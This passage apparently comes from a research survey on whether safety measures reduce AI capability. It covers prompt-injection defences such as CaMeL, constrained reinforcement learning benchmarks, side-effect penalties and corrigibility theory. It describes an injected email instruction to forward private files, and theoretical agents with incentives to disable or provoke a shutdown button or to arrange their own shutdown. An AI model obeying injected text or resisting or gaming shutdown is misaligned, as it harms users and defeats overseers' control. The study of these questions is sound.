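Some safeguards restrict an agent so that outsiders cannot hijack it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email with an instruction to forward private files. CaMeL, a defence that several research teams have adapted, splits the agent into two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a computer program. The other reads emails and web pages but cannot choose actions. An injected instruction can change the data the plan uses, but it can't add a step.

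In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. They ran five models with and without it on 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, which implies an average of about 27 for the other three. In separate tests with planted attacks, CaMeL reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and a stricter version stopped them all. The stricter version lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

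Stronger models lost less performance, which counts against the idea that a firm constraint must reduce performance more in capable systems than in weaker ones. But the tasks were also easier for the stronger models, as in the early experiments on model size.

Most of the failures occurred because the system had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that the planner wrote in advance. In some failed tasks, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the system continued with the fixed plan anyway.

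CaMeL should therefore hinder agents little on long tasks that are easy to foresee. For example, a planner could write a short loop to rename three thousand files. CaMeL should hinder agents a lot on tasks that depend on what the agent discovers, even if they take only a few steps. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses the same distinction to evaluate a related defence, FIDES, comparing tasks whose steps depend on the data with tasks whose steps do not.

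*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this explanation. Most earlier tests of such defences used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which only 6 of the 97 tasks require a change of plan. The other 91 include paying a bill stored in a file, where the agent reads the file and sends the money. CaMeL does well on such tasks. *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain genuine instructions the agent has to follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

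| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Applications per task | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Tools available | 20 | 33 |
| Tasks that require replanning | 6 of 97 | 60 of 60 |

On the new tasks, CaMeL and two other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness. Two classifiers that screen incoming text for injected instructions reduced success to nearly zero because they could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. These results support Branwen's prediction that restricted systems fall further behind as tasks depend more on trial and error. They are weaker evidence about the effect of task length, since the new tasks differ from the old ones in many ways at once.

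*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer, where plans must allow in advance for surprises such as a cookie notice or a misplaced window. The plans contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that went unused in a given run. With these plans, leading models kept at most 57% of their unrestricted performance on the OSWorld benchmark. Some small open models improved by up to 19%, presumably because they gained a better planner along with the restriction.

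Some defences don't reduce performance most on the hardest tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o completed AgentDojo tasks while under attack. One defence used a classifier to look for injected instructions, and another repeated the user's request after each tool's output.

| Task type | No defence | Injection classifier | Repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 78.2% | 34.5% | 81.0% |
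| Slack messaging | 65.1% | 27.0% | 64.8% |
| Office work | 50.2% | 32.6% | 76.5% |
| Travel | 50.0% | 34.1% | 57.4% |

The classifier cut successes by more than half in banking and messaging, where the undefended agent did best, and by about a third in office work and travel. The log-odds of success fell by 1.92 in banking and 0.66 in travel. The undefended scores are only a rough guide to difficulty, since they come from the system under test and the attacks caused some of the failures. Repeating the request raised success on three of the four task types, because keeping an agent on its task makes it both safer and more useful when someone is trying to distract it.

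### Separating length from difficulty

A constraint can lower success more on long tasks than on short ones even if it does no more harm at each stage. Suppose it lowers success on ten-step tasks from 90% to 85%. If a forty-step task is equivalent to four of these in a row, the agent should succeed 65.6% of the time without the constraint (0.9⁴) and 52.2% with it (0.85⁴). The loss grows from 5 points to 13.4 only because the task is longer. If the constrained agent succeeded on only 40% of forty-step tasks, the constraint would be doing additional damage on the longer tasks.

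Researchers can check for this by calculating the cost per step,

m = ln(s₀ ÷ s₁) ÷ n,

where s₀ and s₁ are the success rates without and with the constraint, and n is the number of steps. In the example, m is 0.006 at both lengths. If m stays the same as tasks get longer, the cost comes from accumulation. If m is higher on harder tasks with the same number of steps, it comes from difficulty.

None of these studies varies task length and a safety constraint separately. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* varies length while keeping the type of task fixed, but does not compare runs with and without a safety constraint. Peters-Gill and colleagues make that comparison, but do not vary the length of a given task. Li and colleagues compare benchmarks that differ in tools and the need to replan as well as in length. In Levy and colleagues' tasks, the number of rules rises with difficulty.

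An experiment could first give an agent a simple job, such as updating 10, 100 or 1,000 customer records, with and without requiring approval. A second set of tasks would all have ten steps but contain zero, one or three surprises, and other agents would rate their difficulty. Running each task several times would show whether the same tasks keep failing, as expected if blocks cluster, or whether failures are scattered, as expected if every step carries a small independent risk.

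## Do limits on harm cost more in harder control problems?

Researchers who train simulated robots can add more hazards to a task, train one agent with a limit on harm and another without, and check whether the gap in their performance widens. In simple cases, the mathematics behind these limits also shows exactly how much a limit lowers performance and why.

### The price of a limit

A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, such as a robot's possible positions, and the actions available in each. An action earns some reward and moves the agent to a new state, often with an element of chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a separate count of harm, such as one unit for every step inside a danger zone. The agent should find the policy π that

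maximises R(π) while keeping D(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the policy's expected total reward, D(π) is its expected total harm, and d is the limit on harm (not a task's difficulty, as in earlier formulas). Because the limit applies to expected harm, an agent may exceed it on one run if it stays far enough below it on others.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of harm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The Lagrangian method finds the penalty by trial and error. It combines reward and harm in one formula,

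L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(D(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is a price on harm. The method then works as follows:

1. Set λ to zero.
2. Find the policy with the highest reward minus λ times harm.
3. Measure that policy's harm. Raise λ if the harm is above d, and lower it, though never below zero, if the harm is below d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Use a mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

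Suppose a delivery robot can cross a crowded lobby or go around it by a corridor. It makes 12 deliveries an hour and has 5 near misses with people on the lobby route, compared with 6 deliveries and 1 near miss on the corridor route. If it spends a share p of its time on the lobby route, it averages 1 + 4p near misses an hour, so a limit of 2 an hour on average allows p to be at most ¼. At p = ¼, it makes 6 + 6 × ¼ = 7.5 deliveries an hour, which is 4.5 fewer than if it always used the lobby.

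The Lagrangian method finds the same mixture. Suppose λ, the penalty per near miss, rises by 0.2 for each near miss above the limit and falls by 0.2 for each one below it. The lobby scores higher when λ is 0, 0.6 and 1.2, so λ keeps rising. At 1.8, the lobby scores 12 − 5 × 1.8 = 3 and the corridor 6 − 1.8 = 4.2, so the robot switches to the corridor. It now has one near miss fewer than the limit allows, so λ falls until the lobby scores higher again at 1.4. From then on, the robot repeats a cycle of one round in the lobby and three in the corridor.

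The two routes are worth the same when the multiplier λ is 1.5. At this value, λ is the number of deliveries an hour the robot loses for each near miss cut from the limit. Lowering the limit from 2 near misses to 1.5 therefore reduces deliveries by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 an hour. If the limit were 5 or more, the robot could always use the lobby, and λ would be zero. If the limit were below 1, neither route would comply and the robot would have to stop.

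The multiplier depends on how much worse the safe route is, and it can change while the unconstrained task stays the same. If the corridor were longer and allowed only 2 deliveries an hour, the multiplier would rise to 2.5, and the robot would make 4.5 deliveries an hour with the best mixture of routes. Without the limit, it would still make 12.

### How much data a limit requires

The robot in this example knows both routes. A real agent has to learn what its actions do, and a limit on harm can make that take longer. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much data an agent needs to get within ε of the best reward that the limit allows. They assumed a simulator that can try any action in any state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of trials is

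- S × A × H³ ÷ ε² for approximate compliance, where the agent may exceed the limit by up to ε
- S × A × H⁵ ÷ (ε² × ζ²) for strict compliance, where the agent may not exceed it at all.

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the planning horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. (In the paper, H appears as 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ.) The slack, ζ, is the gap between the limit and the harm done by the safest possible policy. In the delivery example, the slack is 2 − 1 = 1 near miss an hour.

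A limit with a little tolerance adds almost nothing to the data an agent needs, because the bound for approximate compliance is the same as the known bound for learning with no constraint. Strict compliance multiplies the requirement by (H ÷ ζ)². With a horizon (H) of 100 steps and a slack (ζ) of 10 units of harm, the agent needs 100 times as much data. Halving the slack raises this to 400 times. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the strict bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

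The extra factor comes from the safety margin. An agent that can only estimate its harm has to aim somewhat below the limit. Each unit of margin can reduce reward by as much as about H ÷ ζ, so even a small margin may lose a lot of reward when slack is small. To keep that loss below ε, the margin can be no wider than about ε × ζ ÷ H, and the agent has to estimate harm that precisely. Replacing ε with this smaller error in the first bound gives the second.

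The extra data that strict limits require on long tasks depends on the slack ζ as well as on the fifth power of H, because ζ is a total over the whole horizon and may grow with the task. If the slack grows in proportion to the horizon, the extra burden doesn't increase. Strict compliance takes 100 times the data at 100 steps with a slack of 10, and also at 1,000 steps with a slack of 100. If the longer task has the same total allowance for harm, so that the slack stays at 10, strict compliance takes 10,000 times the data.

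Later work supports this reading. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) measures reward and harm as averages per step. Its bound for strict compliance also grows with 1 ÷ (ε² × ζ²), but without the fifth power of the horizon. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a bound with the same powers of H, ε and ζ as the one from Vaswani and colleagues, but for an agent that must learn by acting, without such a simulator.

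These bounds give the amount of data the agent needs to get close to the best policy that complies with the limit. They don't measure how well that policy performs, and it may be much worse than the best policy without a limit. Even with unlimited data, the delivery robot would make 7.5 deliveries instead of 12. If the corridor were as quick as the lobby, the limit would not reduce the robot's final number of deliveries, but the robot might need a great deal of data to find that out. Experiments that stop training after a fixed number of steps combine the loss caused by the limit itself with the loss from incomplete learning.

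### Robots among hazards

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the first widely used set of such experiments. Three simulated robots (the simple Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) go to a goal, press buttons or push a box. Level 1 has some hazards, such as danger zones and moving obstacles, and level 2 has many more. Ray and colleagues trained agents with and without a limit of 25 units of harm per 1,000-step run.

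Each agent's reward was measured relative to that of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method with no limit on harm. Averaged over nine tasks, the Lagrangian version of PPO, which has to meet a limit, earned 35% of PPO's reward at level 1 and 13% at level 2. When a second method, TRPO, had to meet the limit, its reward fell from 113% to 51% of PPO's at level 1, and from 106% to 15% at level 2. Both methods therefore lost a larger share of their reward at level 2, which has more hazards.

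*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated and extended these environments. The table uses results for TRPO and its Lagrangian version from the *On-Policy Algorithms* documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. The limit is again 25.

| Robot, task and level | Reward without limit | Harm without limit | Reward with limit | Harm with limit | Share of reward lost |
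|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal, 1 | 27.2 | 46 | 18.5 | 23 | 32% |
| Point, goal, 2 | 25.6 | 202 | 4.6 | 26 | 82% |
| Car, goal, 1 | 36.6 | 56 | 27.0 | 27 | 26% |
| Car, goal, 2 | 32.2 | 191 | 3.7 | 40 | 89% |
| Point, buttons, 1 | 30.6 | 134 | 6.9 | 31 | 77% |
| Point, buttons, 2 | 28.8 | 170 | 5.4 | 25 | 81% |
| Car, buttons, 1 | 22.0 | 343 | −0.4 | 38 | 102% |
| Car, buttons, 2 | 20.5 | 316 | −1.7 | 20 | 108% |

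The gap widened on the goal tasks, from 8.7 points to 21.0 for Point and from 9.6 to 28.5 for Car, but hardly changed on the button tasks. The tasks differ in how much harm the unconstrained agent does, which rises about fourfold between levels on the goal tasks but is high at both levels on the button tasks. Across all eight rows, the share of reward lost closely tracks the unconstrained agent's harm, from about 30% where the harm is around 50 to all of it where the harm is above 300.

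The unconstrained agents' scores fell by only 6 to 12% from level 1 to level 2, so level 2 is only slightly harder if difficulty means how rarely comparable systems succeed. The extra hazards mainly make the quick route differ more from the safe route, as the longer corridor did in the delivery example.

The robot's body is a better test of difficulty, because a four-legged robot has to learn to walk before it can avoid anything. In Safety Gym, the limit reduced TRPO's reward by about 61% with Point, 68% with Car and 92% with the four-legged Doggo, even though Ray and colleagues gave Doggo ten times as much training. The algorithms could teach Doggo to walk and the simpler robots to avoid hazards, but they struggled to teach Doggo both at once.

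Another group of OmniSafe results does not show the same pattern. Six simulated bodies earn reward for moving fast, but exceeding a speed limit counts as harm. The humanoid has the most joints to coordinate, yet it lost the smallest share of the reward it earned with PPO, 27% compared with 45 to 59% for the other five. This may be because a humanoid typically earns much of its reward just for staying upright, which a speed limit does not prevent.

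### Six games at three levels

HASARD, a benchmark from 2025, uses the engine of the video game Doom. The agent plays six games and sees only the picture on the screen. Depending on the game, it collects weapons without carrying too much (Armament Burden), gathers items above lava (Volcanic Venture), picks up medicine among harmful items (Remedy Rush), fires rockets at enemies among bystanders (Collateral Damage), climbs down a cave (Precipice Plunge), or explodes barrels near bystanders (Detonator's Dilemma). Each game has three levels.

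The tables compare PPO without a limit to PPOPID, a Lagrangian version that adjusts the penalty for harm more smoothly. PPOPID did best overall among the methods that met the limits. The first table gives rewards, with the share of reward lost in brackets.

| Game | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 → 9.0 (7%) | 4.2 → 5.5 (30% gain) | 2.0 → 2.8 (40% gain) |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 → 45.2 (12%) | 38.3 → 33.5 (13%) | 42.2 → 25.8 (39%) |
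| Remedy Rush | 50.8 → 38.2 (25%) | 61.9 → 32.9 (47%) | 53.2 → 13.5 (75%) |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 → 43.3 (45%) | 53.6 → 27.2 (49%) | 34.9 → 14.5 (58%) |
| Precipice Plunge | 243 → 232 (5%) | 325 → 162 (50%) | 487 → 54 (89%) |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 → 26.5 (11%) | 40.1 → 20.8 (48%) | 49.4 → 20.5 (58%) |

The second table gives the harm done by the same agents.

| Game | Limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
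|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 109 → 50 | 100 → 50 | 118 → 34 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 173 → 51 | 186 → 50 | 348 → 49 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 52 → 4.9 | 62 → 5.2 | 68 → 5.1 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 41 → 5.0 | 61 → 5.1 | 84 → 5.0 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 476 → 44 | 608 → 51 | 894 → 50 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 14 → 5.3 | 20 → 4.9 | 24 → 4.9 |

On average, the limit on harm reduced the reward by 17% at level 1, 29% at level 2 and 47% at level 3. The share lost grew in five of the six games. In Collateral Damage, the gap in points shrank from 35 to 20 because the unconstrained score also fell. As with test scores, whether the loss grows with difficulty can depend on the scale used to measure it.

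Higher levels are not always harder for an agent that ignores harm. In Precipice Plunge, PPO's reward doubled between levels 1 and 3 because it jumps straight down a cave that gets deeper with each level. The limit on harm rules out jumping, and the safe way down gets harder as the pillars start to move. PPO's score fell steadily in only two games. In Collateral Damage, the share of the score lost to the limit grew moderately, while in Armament Burden the limit became an advantage. An overloaded agent moves slowly in that game, so the limit on weight probably steered the agent towards loads it could deliver faster.

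A separate experiment on level 1 of Remedy Rush shows how the price changes as safety gets stricter. The researchers trained agents with four fixed penalties on harm:

| Penalty per unit of harm | Reward | Harm | Reward lost per unit of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 50.5 | – |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Avoiding the last few units of harm reduced reward more than twice as much per unit as avoiding the first 27. The theory predicts this direction. Because an agent can always mix two policies, each further unit of harm avoided lowers the best achievable reward by at least as much as the one before.

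### The limit or the algorithm?

An agent may lose reward because no safe policy does better, or because the algorithm failed to find one that does. Some of the Safety-Gymnasium losses are failures of learning. A robot could meet the limit by running the unconstrained policy on a fraction of its runs and standing still on the rest, assuming a robot at rest does no harm. On the first Car button task, that fraction would be 25 ÷ 343, or 7%, and the average reward would be 1.6. The Lagrangian agent earned −0.4. It also did worse than this mixture on the second Car button task and the second Car goal task, where it exceeded the limit as well.

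Changing the algorithm can recover some of the loss. One of OmniSafe's methods ends a run as soon as the agent uses up its allowance of harm, which gives the agent a reason to avoid hazards for as long as possible. At level 2 of the goal task, this method scored 8.6 with Point and 7.1 with Car, about twice as much as the Lagrangian version of TRPO but still far below the unconstrained scores.

The order of training matters too. At level 3 of Remedy Rush, an agent trained only on that level for 300 million steps earned a reward of 6.7, while one trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn earned 18.8 and still met the limit. In Collateral Damage, training on each level in turn raised the reward from 11.5 to 15.3.

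HASARD's researchers also recorded a person playing each game ten times, who almost always kept within the limits. At level 1, this player equalled or beat unconstrained PPO in five games, so limits at that level need not cost an able player much. At level 3, the player earned less than PPO in five:

| Game, level 3 | PPO without limit | PPOPID with limit | Person with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 2.0 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
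| Volcanic Venture | 42.2 | 25.8 | 35.3 |
| Remedy Rush | 53.2 | 13.5 | 36.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 34.9 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Precipice Plunge | 487 | 54 | 105 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 49.4 | 20.5 | 37.1 |

The person recovered more than half of the gap between PPOPID and PPO in Remedy Rush and Detonator's Dilemma, but only about an eighth in Precipice Plunge. The comparison is rough because the person could use more actions than the agents and might have scored higher without a limit. But it suggests that a large part of the growing gap comes from the algorithms, and that some of it would remain for a much better player.

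The person's advantage came mostly from strategy. In the periodically dark levels of Remedy Rush, a player can look for night-vision goggles before collecting anything. In Detonator's Dilemma, a player can push a barrel away from bystanders before blowing it up. None of the algorithms learned these strategies, because the first step earns no reward. A limit on harm can therefore turn an easy task into one that requires planning, and an agent that plans badly will lose the most. Here the limit leaves only solutions that need stronger general methods, whereas in the mechanism Yudkowsky and Soares describe, it weakens the methods themselves.

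Limits with no tolerance were the hardest to learn under. In another version of HASARD, any violation ends the run or brings a severe setback. At level 1, a Lagrangian agent earned almost no reward in five of the six games because it became too cautious to try anything. When the limit is zero, even a perfectly safe policy has no slack, and the strict bound on data grows to infinity as slack approaches zero. In the sixth game, Precipice Plunge, the agent learned to climb down safely and earned 194. Ordinary PPO earned 38 because its run ended after its first leap.

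### Penalties on side effects

A limit on harm requires someone to define the harm in advance. Side-effect penalties try to avoid this by discouraging any large, unnecessary change to the agent's surroundings. One method, attainable utility preservation, lowers the reward for an action a in state s to

r(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|,

where Q measures how well the agent could pursue some unrelated goal afterwards, and ∅ means doing nothing. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer do anything that requires the vase, so it pays a penalty even if nobody mentioned vases. The designer chooses λ, which stays fixed.

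Early tests used tiny grid worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder setting based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. The agent has to build or remove certain patterns and should leave the rest alone. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the grid worlds had a handful of fixed layouts with one immediate side effect in each, while SafeLife generates its layouts at random and offers many ways to do damage, and a small disturbance there can grow into chaos over time.

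*SafeLife 1.0* said that penalties of this kind needed more work before they could be used in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using a single randomly generated goal for Q. Their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with what they call "modest overhead". This penalty therefore remained practical in a much more complicated world. But preserving one random goal is a loose requirement, since an agent can do plenty of damage that doesn't affect that goal. A penalty that prevented nearly all side effects might add more overhead.

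### From robots to language models

SafeRLHF, one of the older safety methods in the experiments on mathematical reasoning, applies the same constrained reinforcement learning to language models. It reduced one model's performance more on harder math problems and another's more on easier ones, so the widening gap in the robot experiments did not reliably carry over to language models.

One possible reason, based on the mathematics, is that the hazards in the robot tasks lie between the agent and its reward. The unconstrained agent therefore does a lot of harm, and the limit forces it to change its route. The best solution to an olympiad problem harms nobody, so a limit on harmful answers still allows it and in principle should not lower the score, however hard the problem is. Any loss must then come from side effects of the training. The robot experiments are more relevant to an agent whose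 quickest plan breaks a rule, such as one that could finish a migration sooner by skipping a backup.

The agents also start with different knowledge. A simulated robot starts with none, and Ray and colleagues point out that the standard methods must keep having accidents to learn about them. A language model has been trained on text about lost files and angry customers before it takes its first action. Its starting knowledge is closer to that of HASARD's human player than to PPO's, so it should need fewer trials to find a safe plan. The data bounds assume an agent without such knowledge, so they probably overstate how much data a language model needs to learn a new rule.

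The slack in a rule may matter more for language-model agents than for most robots. An instruction never to delete a customer's records allows no violations, and a longer job gives an agent more chances to commit one. An agent unsure whether an action would break the rule has to do less or ask. The theory predicts that such rules will be hard to learn on long tasks where even careful work carries some risk, and much easier where a developer can tolerate or undo a rare mistake.

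## Does accepting correction and shutdown cost capability?

An agent that accepts correction and shutdown may perform worse because it gives up good plans, waits for decisions or does extra work so that people can still stop it. It may also stop when nobody with authority has asked it to. When an operator stops an agent, the unfinished task is not a capability loss, because the operator chose it. Most of what researchers know about capability losses from accepting correction and shutdown comes from mathematical models and very small experiments.

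### What a shutdown button requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent chooses whatever action gives the highest expected value of a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. They listed five requirements for that function:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
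3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any other agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

The fifth requirement is that the agent lose no capability. The second and third are hard to meet together. Suppose an agent expects to score 100 if it keeps working. If it would score 0 for shutting down, it gains by disabling the shutdown button. If it would score 150 for shutting down, it gains by provoking someone into pressing the button.

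Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed, sets the two scores equal and keeps them equal. Let U_N be the score for normal work and U_S the score for shutting down properly. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses, given a] − E[U_S if someone presses, given a],

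where E means the expected value. An agent that expects 100 from working then also expects 100 if someone presses the button, so it will pay nothing to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues proved that, until a press, this agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press. By that measure, the capability cost is zero on tasks of every difficulty, provided nobody interrupts.

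Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The same certainty makes it plan as if the shutdown button will never matter, so it does not make the machines obey the button if doing so takes even slightly more effort. This breaks the fourth requirement.

The agent also gains by arranging to be shut down after bad luck. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected value is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, heads is the only outcome without a press, so its expected value is 10.

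This could reduce performance. Suppose we change the example so that tails is a setback from which the agent could still earn 6. An ordinary agent averages 8. The indifferent agent still builds the arm, shuts down half the time and averages 5 from real work. If a project has three such coin flips, the agent finishes only one run in eight. Long projects have more setbacks, so the loss would grow with task length. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this fault.

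They found the problem with the machinery harder to fix, because the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth. An agent must spend some time and effort to keep its creations easy to shut down, and they could not say how much. It shouldn't be unlimited, since the agent might then check its own off switch forever. The effort needed probably rises with the number of programs and helpers a project requires, which may be none for a hard proof and hundreds for a long engineering job.

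In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) later designed a safety layer for agents of this type and proved that it removes their incentive to resist changes to their goals. The proof applies to a detailed mathematical model of the agent, so it does not establish how much such a layer would reduce the capability of a system whose goals come from training.

### When deferring beats acting

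In utility indifference, the agent learns nothing from the button press. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the press as useful information. In the paper's model, a robot is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose an AI's proposed action is worth +10 or −10 to a person, with equal chance. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. If the AI defers and the person always knows which case it is, they allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and corrigibility makes the AI more useful than it would be if it acted at once or switched off.

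Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability e, whichever case it is. Deferring is then worth

½ × (1 − e) × 10 − ½ × e × 10 = 5 − 10e.

Deferring is still worth 4 when the overseer errs 10% of the time. The benefit disappears only when the error rate reaches 50%, which is no better than chance.

An agent that is usually right has less to gain. If the action is bad with probability w, acting at once is worth 10 − 20w and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − w − e). As long as acting is better than switching off, the cost of deferring is the difference,

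10 × (e − w).

Deferring therefore starts to cost performance when the overseer is wrong more often than the agent. The error rates in this table are invented:

| Task | Agent wrong | Overseer wrong | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5% | 2% | 9.0 | 9.3 | −0.3 |
| Hard, but easy to check | 30% | 5% | 4.0 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| Equally hard for both | 30% | 30% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
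| Hard for the overseer only | 5% | 40% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Accepting correction and shutdown reduces an agent's capability more on hard tasks if the overseer's error rate rises faster than the agent's. This might happen when the agent has become much more capable than the people checking it. Overseers probably make more mistakes on hard tasks, but the agent does too, so the overseers' extra mistakes alone don't make the loss larger.

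The effect on performance also depends on the kind of mistake the overseer makes. An overseer who approves everything adds no safety but leaves performance unchanged, apart from the delay. Performance falls only when the overseer refuses good actions. Anthropic's testers mostly erred by approving bad actions, rejecting only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions. If an agent errs on 5% of its actions and its overseer catches 13.6% of those errors, wrongly refusing about 0.7% of the good actions would cancel the benefit, assuming a wrong refusal does as much harm as catching an error prevents. On a hard task, the result depends on whether people who cannot follow a plan tend to approve it or reject it.

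Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled an imperfect human who errs mainly when little is at stake, rather than modeling difficulty in this way. The human's chance of a mistake over an action worth U or −U is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(U ÷ β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. With U at 10, the chance is 2% if β is 2.5 and 27% if β is 10. They also say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

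A designer can make a robot more willing to defer by making it less sure of what people want than the evidence justifies. In simulations, this lowered the value of the robot's work because it became worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff between a robot so certain that it may resist an irrational overseer and one so uncertain that it is too inefficient to be useful. Hard, open-ended tasks often offer many actions, so the loss may be larger on them, although the number of actions is not a direct measure of difficulty. An agent whose uncertainty matched the evidence would avoid this loss.

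### A limit on unusual actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits how hard a system optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a safer alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks them by how well they seem to serve the goal and picks one at random from the best fraction q, such as the top 1%.

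Ordinary people rarely sabotage an off switch, and the quantilizer inherits some of that restraint. If an ordinary person takes action a with probability p(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most p(a) ÷ q. Multiplying by the harm each action does and adding up gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm of ordinary actions.

At q = 1%, a disaster that ordinary behaviour causes once in a million tasks happens at most once in 10,000 tasks. The designer needs to know only that ordinary actions do little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

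Quantilizers give the clearest mathematical case of a loss of capability that grows with task difficulty. Suppose a fraction r of ordinary attempts at a task succeed, and the system can recognise the successful ones. A maximiser, which always takes the best action, succeeds every time. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of ordinary attempts, succeeds every time if r is at least q, and with probability r ÷ q if r is smaller.

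| Ordinary attempts that succeed | Success of a maximiser | Success of a quantilizer, q = 1% | Harm limit needed for certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 times ordinary |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 100% | 100 times ordinary |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 1,000 times ordinary |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 1,000,000 times ordinary |

A better algorithm cannot avoid the loss. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score of any method that caps each action's probability at the same multiple of its ordinary probability.

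The limit is tighter on longer tasks. If a system quantilizes each step separately, the multiples compound, so two steps at q = 10% allow a 100-fold increase in harm. To keep the total increase within 100-fold, the system can pick from the best 63% of options at each step of a 10-step task, but must pick from the best 95.5% at each step of a 100-step task, where it would behave almost like the people it copies.

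The limit applies equally to a rare proof and a rare act of sabotage, though only the sabotage is dangerous. A designer could therefore use a less strict limit where no answer can do much harm, as in pure mathematics. Starting from a more capable source of ordinary actions also helps. If a language model's normal attempts at a task succeed one time in 20, a quantilizer built on that model with q at 5% loses no capability on the task, even if people succeed only once in a million. But the harm limit then depends on how safe that model's ordinary behaviour is.

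### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an approach that researchers can test by training agents. Each agent should prefer better results to worse ones when runs have the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths. When it is free to choose, it should pick a length at random and then do as well as it can in that time. Thornley argues that, under some further assumptions, such an agent would never accept a worse result at every length just to change when it gets shut down.

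Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid. Each run ended after a few moves unless the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. The agent played the same grid many times without remembering earlier runs, and its reward for a coin was

λ^(N − (i − 1) ÷ k) × c ÷ m.
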